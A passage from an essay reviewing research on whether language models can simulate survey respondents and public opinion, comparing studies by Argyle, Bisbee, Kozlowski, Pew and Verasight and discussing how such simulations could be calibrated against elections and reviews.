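The results for 2020 are the most impressive because GPT-3's training text ended in 2019. But the descriptions included each person's party, and most Americans vote for their party, so the natural baseline is to predict that everyone does. Agreement was 97 per cent for strong partisans but, in 2020, only 53 per cent for independents who leaned towards neither party, little better than chance. GPT-3 also underestimated Trump's share by 4.5 points in 2016 and overestimated it by 6 in 2020, so a researcher could not have used the 2016 error to correct the 2020 estimate.

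Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, reached a much less favourable conclusion. They gave ChatGPT similar descriptions of 7,530 participants in the same survey and asked how warmly each person felt towards 16 groups, such as Muslims or Republicans, on a scale from 0 to 100. The overall averages were close to the human ones, but the simulated answers varied too little, and simulated partisans were more hostile to the other side than real ones.

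Social scientists usually want to know how opinions relate to characteristics such as age or income. When Bisbee and colleagues estimated these relationships from people's survey answers and from the model's, 48 per cent of the estimates differed significantly, and about a third of those pointed in the opposite direction. The same prompt also gave different results in April and July 2023, because OpenAI had changed the model.

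The two studies conflict less than they appear to, because they used different models and predicted different things. Someone's party predicts their vote between two parties far better than it predicts their feelings towards Muslims. The disagreement matters more for how researchers should use silicon samples. Argyle and colleagues recommend using them to plan studies before paying human participants, and note that one of their experiments cost $29. But planning requires answers that vary about as much as people's do. In one example, Bisbee and colleagues calculated from ChatGPT's answers that 33 partisans would be enough to detect a rise in hostility between the parties, while the human answers imply that nearly ten times as many are needed.

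### Asking 2019 about a pandemic

A model whose training ended before an event cannot recall how people reacted to it. Kozlowski, Kwon and Evans (2024, *In Silico Sociology*) therefore questioned GPT-3, whose training text ended in October 2019, about COVID-19 to find out whether the political split over the pandemic followed from beliefs Americans already held or whether politicians had created it.

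Each prompt described the speaker as either a strong liberal who had voted for Hillary Clinton or a strong conservative who had voted for Trump, then briefly explained the pandemic. The researchers covered 49 issues in 179 wordings and sampled 500 answers to each wording from each side, for a total of 179,000 answers. They first tried the method on 37 questions about established issues such as abortion and gun control. For 35 of those questions, most wordings gave the correct partisan difference.

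On the pandemic, GPT-3 matched the real partisan difference in 84 per cent of cases. The simulated liberals were more willing to be vaccinated and to wear masks, and the simulated conservatives more often wanted to leave both to individual choice. The result could plausibly have gone the other way, because psychologists have linked conservatism to fear of threats and contamination, and Republicans had been more worried than Democrats about Ebola in 2014.

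The 84 per cent figure measures only how often the model predicted the direction of a difference correctly. A model that predicted a gap of two points where the real one was forty would get full credit, and guessing would be right half the time. Many of the questions also overlap, so the correct predictions are not independent, although the result remained significant when the researchers allowed for this. The researchers chose the questions after the pandemic had become political, which may have favoured issues with a clear split.

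The errors are harder to interpret. GPT-3 wrongly predicted that conservatives would be more afraid of the virus than liberals, and more in favour of requiring proof of vaccination on planes. Kozlowski and colleagues suggest that such errors may show where history took an unexpected turn. The simulated conservatives often described the virus as a foreign weapon, and a politician could have presented it that way. This explanation makes the method difficult to refute. A correct prediction counts as evidence that the split was predictable, but a wrong one may reflect either a fault in the model or a surprise in history, and the output doesn't show which.

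### Larger models and digital twins

Some of the problems with older models like GPT-3 and the first ChatGPT were probably due to their limited ability. *Scaling LLMs Improves Social Simulation Fidelity in Most Cases* (2026) tested 85 models and found that simulations of people's opinions generally improve quickly as models grow. Simulations of opinions that are rare in English web text improved more slowly, as did forecasts of how opinions change. Ma and Powell, in *Can Large Language Models Predict Associations Among Human Attitudes?*, found that GPT-4o could reproduce the correlations between people's attitudes, even when the topics were unrelated.

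Better information about each person may help as well. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024) argues for basing each simulation on a real person's detailed account of themselves. A simulation of a particular person is often called a digital twin.

In recent Pew Research Center tests, surveys of digital twins estimated public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults (Smith, 2026, *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*). Pew's companion report, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (2026), found that the twins also exaggerated the differences between demographic groups and made some answers look almost universal. One likely reason is that models favour the most common answer, which Li, Li and Qiu (2025) suggest is why silicon samples lack variety.

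The survey company Verasight ran four experiments, described by Morris, Leff and Enns in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* One system came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of Trump and 1.8 points on which party people planned to vote for in congressional elections. On newer or less prominent questions, it was wrong by up to 12.8 points. Newer models did not help. (Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has an interest in this result, as companies that sell simulations have in the opposite one.)

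### Testing the step from games to society

The case for games rested on bounded moves, a complete answer key, plentiful records, and complex play that arises from a few rules. Society is complex too, but the other three premises hold much less well outside games.

Chess players agree on how a bishop moves, but in 2020 Americans disagreed about whether a person without a mask in a shop was breaking a rule at all, and many changed their minds within months. Chess rules have changed too, but a researcher can look up the date of a change and separate the older games. The covid model was trained on more than a year of tweets all at once, so its answer about masks would mix opinions from different periods. Feldman and colleagues suggest training a separate model for each period, which would help but leave less text for each.

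A program can list every legal reply in chess, but not every acceptable way to finish "Dr. Fauci is a". The covid model produced both "hero" and "liar", and people really wrote both. A test therefore has to check how often the model gives each answer, and a survey is the closest thing to an answer key for that. Surveys have errors too. In the 2020 survey that Argyle and colleagues used, 41.2 per cent of participants who chose one of the two main candidates reported voting for Trump, who won about 48 per cent of such votes in the election. GPT-3's figure was 47.2 per cent, much closer to the election result than to the survey it was supposed to match.

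A chess record includes every move by both players, but a collection of tweets leaves out people who don't use Twitter, who read without posting, or who discussed the pandemic without using the keywords. Researchers can adjust for age or education, as in the graduate example, but not for the differences between people of the same age and education who post and those who don't. Feldman and Bucchiarone warned that models tend to miss rare patterns, and expected that these would still require human researchers.

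The chess data describe moves that were played, such as "White moves knight from g1 to f3", whereas a tweet in favour of masks does not show that its author wears one. Kozlowski's simulated liberals were more likely to say they would get vaccinated. This predicts what people say rather than what they do, and the surveys used to check such predictions mostly contain statements too.

A program can identify an illegal chess move from the game alone, but a wrong distribution of opinions is harder to detect because every answer in it can be believable. The Yelp model's favourable reviews after "No vegetarian options" read like ordinary reviews, and the researchers recognized the problem only because they had real reviews with star ratings. If they had been studying tweets, which have no star ratings, they might have reported that diners do not mind a lack of vegetarian food.

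### The game as a known weight

The best defence of the method accepts all these differences. If a kitchen scale reads one kilogram when a one-kilogram weight is put on it, a cook can trust it with flour, even though the weight doesn't resemble flour. Similarly, chess was used to test whether fine-tuning a model, sampling from it and parsing the output gives back what was in the training text, and it didn't need to resemble public opinion to do that.

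This defence has some force. If GPT-2 had been unable to reproduce how people play chess, there would have been no reason to prompt it about Fauci. A chess model trained on only 50,000 lines moved each type of piece about as often as people do but made many illegal moves, so Feldman and Bucchiarone concluded that a small collection of text can be used to answer broad questions but not detailed ones. The chinavirus model was trained on fewer than 15,000 tweets, so on this evidence the general hostility to Fauci in its output deserves more trust than any particular claim it contains about him.

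A poll measures how many people hold a view, and the closest equivalent in the chess experiment is the share of moves made by each piece, not the low rate of illegal moves. The model's share of pawn moves was 6.7 percentage points too high, which would be a large error in an opinion poll. Every new subject also requires a newly trained model, so chess can calibrate only the procedure. We still need evidence that the procedure's error stays about the same from one subject to another.

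The Yelp study improves on this method by including known information in the training text. Each training review had a fixed format and a star rating, so the researchers could check whether the model reproduced both. In a preliminary test on ratings and votes alone, models trained on at least 50,000 lines made no format errors, and their statistics closely matched the real ones. Someone studying tweets could add known facts to the text in the same way. However, the model that was wrong about vegetarian options had also reproduced the distribution of star ratings almost perfectly, so this kind of check did not reveal its error on that specific question.

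### What reviews and elections would have to show

Between chess and public opinion lie subjects with a partial answer key.

| Subject | Known answer | What remains unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews with ratings | The writer's stars | Customers who write no review |
| Elections | The votes | Opinions on particular issues, people who don't vote |
| Surveys | The participants' answers | People who refuse, questions nobody has asked |

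Elections are the most valuable of these because a vote is an action, and the count includes people who never post anything. Cerina and Duch (2026), in *Artificially intelligent opinion polling*, tested a method that relies more on data from real people than silicon samples do. They sampled social media accounts that had posted about the candidates before the 2020 presidential election, and used a language model to estimate each owner's characteristics and voting behaviour from the posts. A statistical model then estimated support within each demographic group and weighted the groups by their size in the population. *Artificially Intelligent Opinion Polling* (2023), an earlier version of the study, describes the estimates as comparable to those of the polling site FiveThirtyEight.

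This is good evidence that social media posts, when properly weighted, contain information about how a country will vote. It is weaker evidence for polling a model in place of people, because the model only read what real people had posted. The researchers also knew the election result when they tested the method. *PoSSUM* (2025) turns a similar approach into an open protocol that other researchers could use to publish estimates before a vote.

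The calibration defence holds only if a method's accuracy on one subject predicts the size of its error on the next. If a method is typically wrong by three points on reviews, its estimates for an election should also be wrong by about three points, with the prompts fixed in advance and the estimates published before the vote. The method should do this repeatedly, because a single success could be luck. It should also do better than a simple alternative, such as the previous result for an election, or the typical sentiment of reviews with the same number of stars for a review.

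Calibration would also have to work on narrow questions, small groups and changes over time, because these are where researchers most need a substitute for a survey. Verasight's results are direct evidence that it does not. The error was about two points on much-polled questions but up to 12.8 points on others, so the first would have been a poor guide to the second. The much-polled questions may be easy because their answers are widely available online, which would make them the worst ones to calibrate with.

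Finally, researchers would need a way to detect likely errors without knowing the correct answers. They could train several models on the same tweets, or reword each prompt, and measure how much the answers disagree. They could use reviews and elections, where the errors are known, to test whether greater disagreement goes with larger errors. If the models gave the same wrong answers, as five models with the same bias towards favourable reviews might, disagreement would be useless as a warning on Twitter.

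Without such a sign, researchers can only check each new question against people's answers. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) takes this approach to consumer research, examining what human evidence about the particular target would justify trusting the simulated answers, and when researchers should correct or abandon them. Researchers would still have to put the question to some real people, though perhaps fewer of them. Pew does not use any simulated opinion in its surveys, according to Deane's *How Pew Research Center is – and is not – using AI in our work* (2026).
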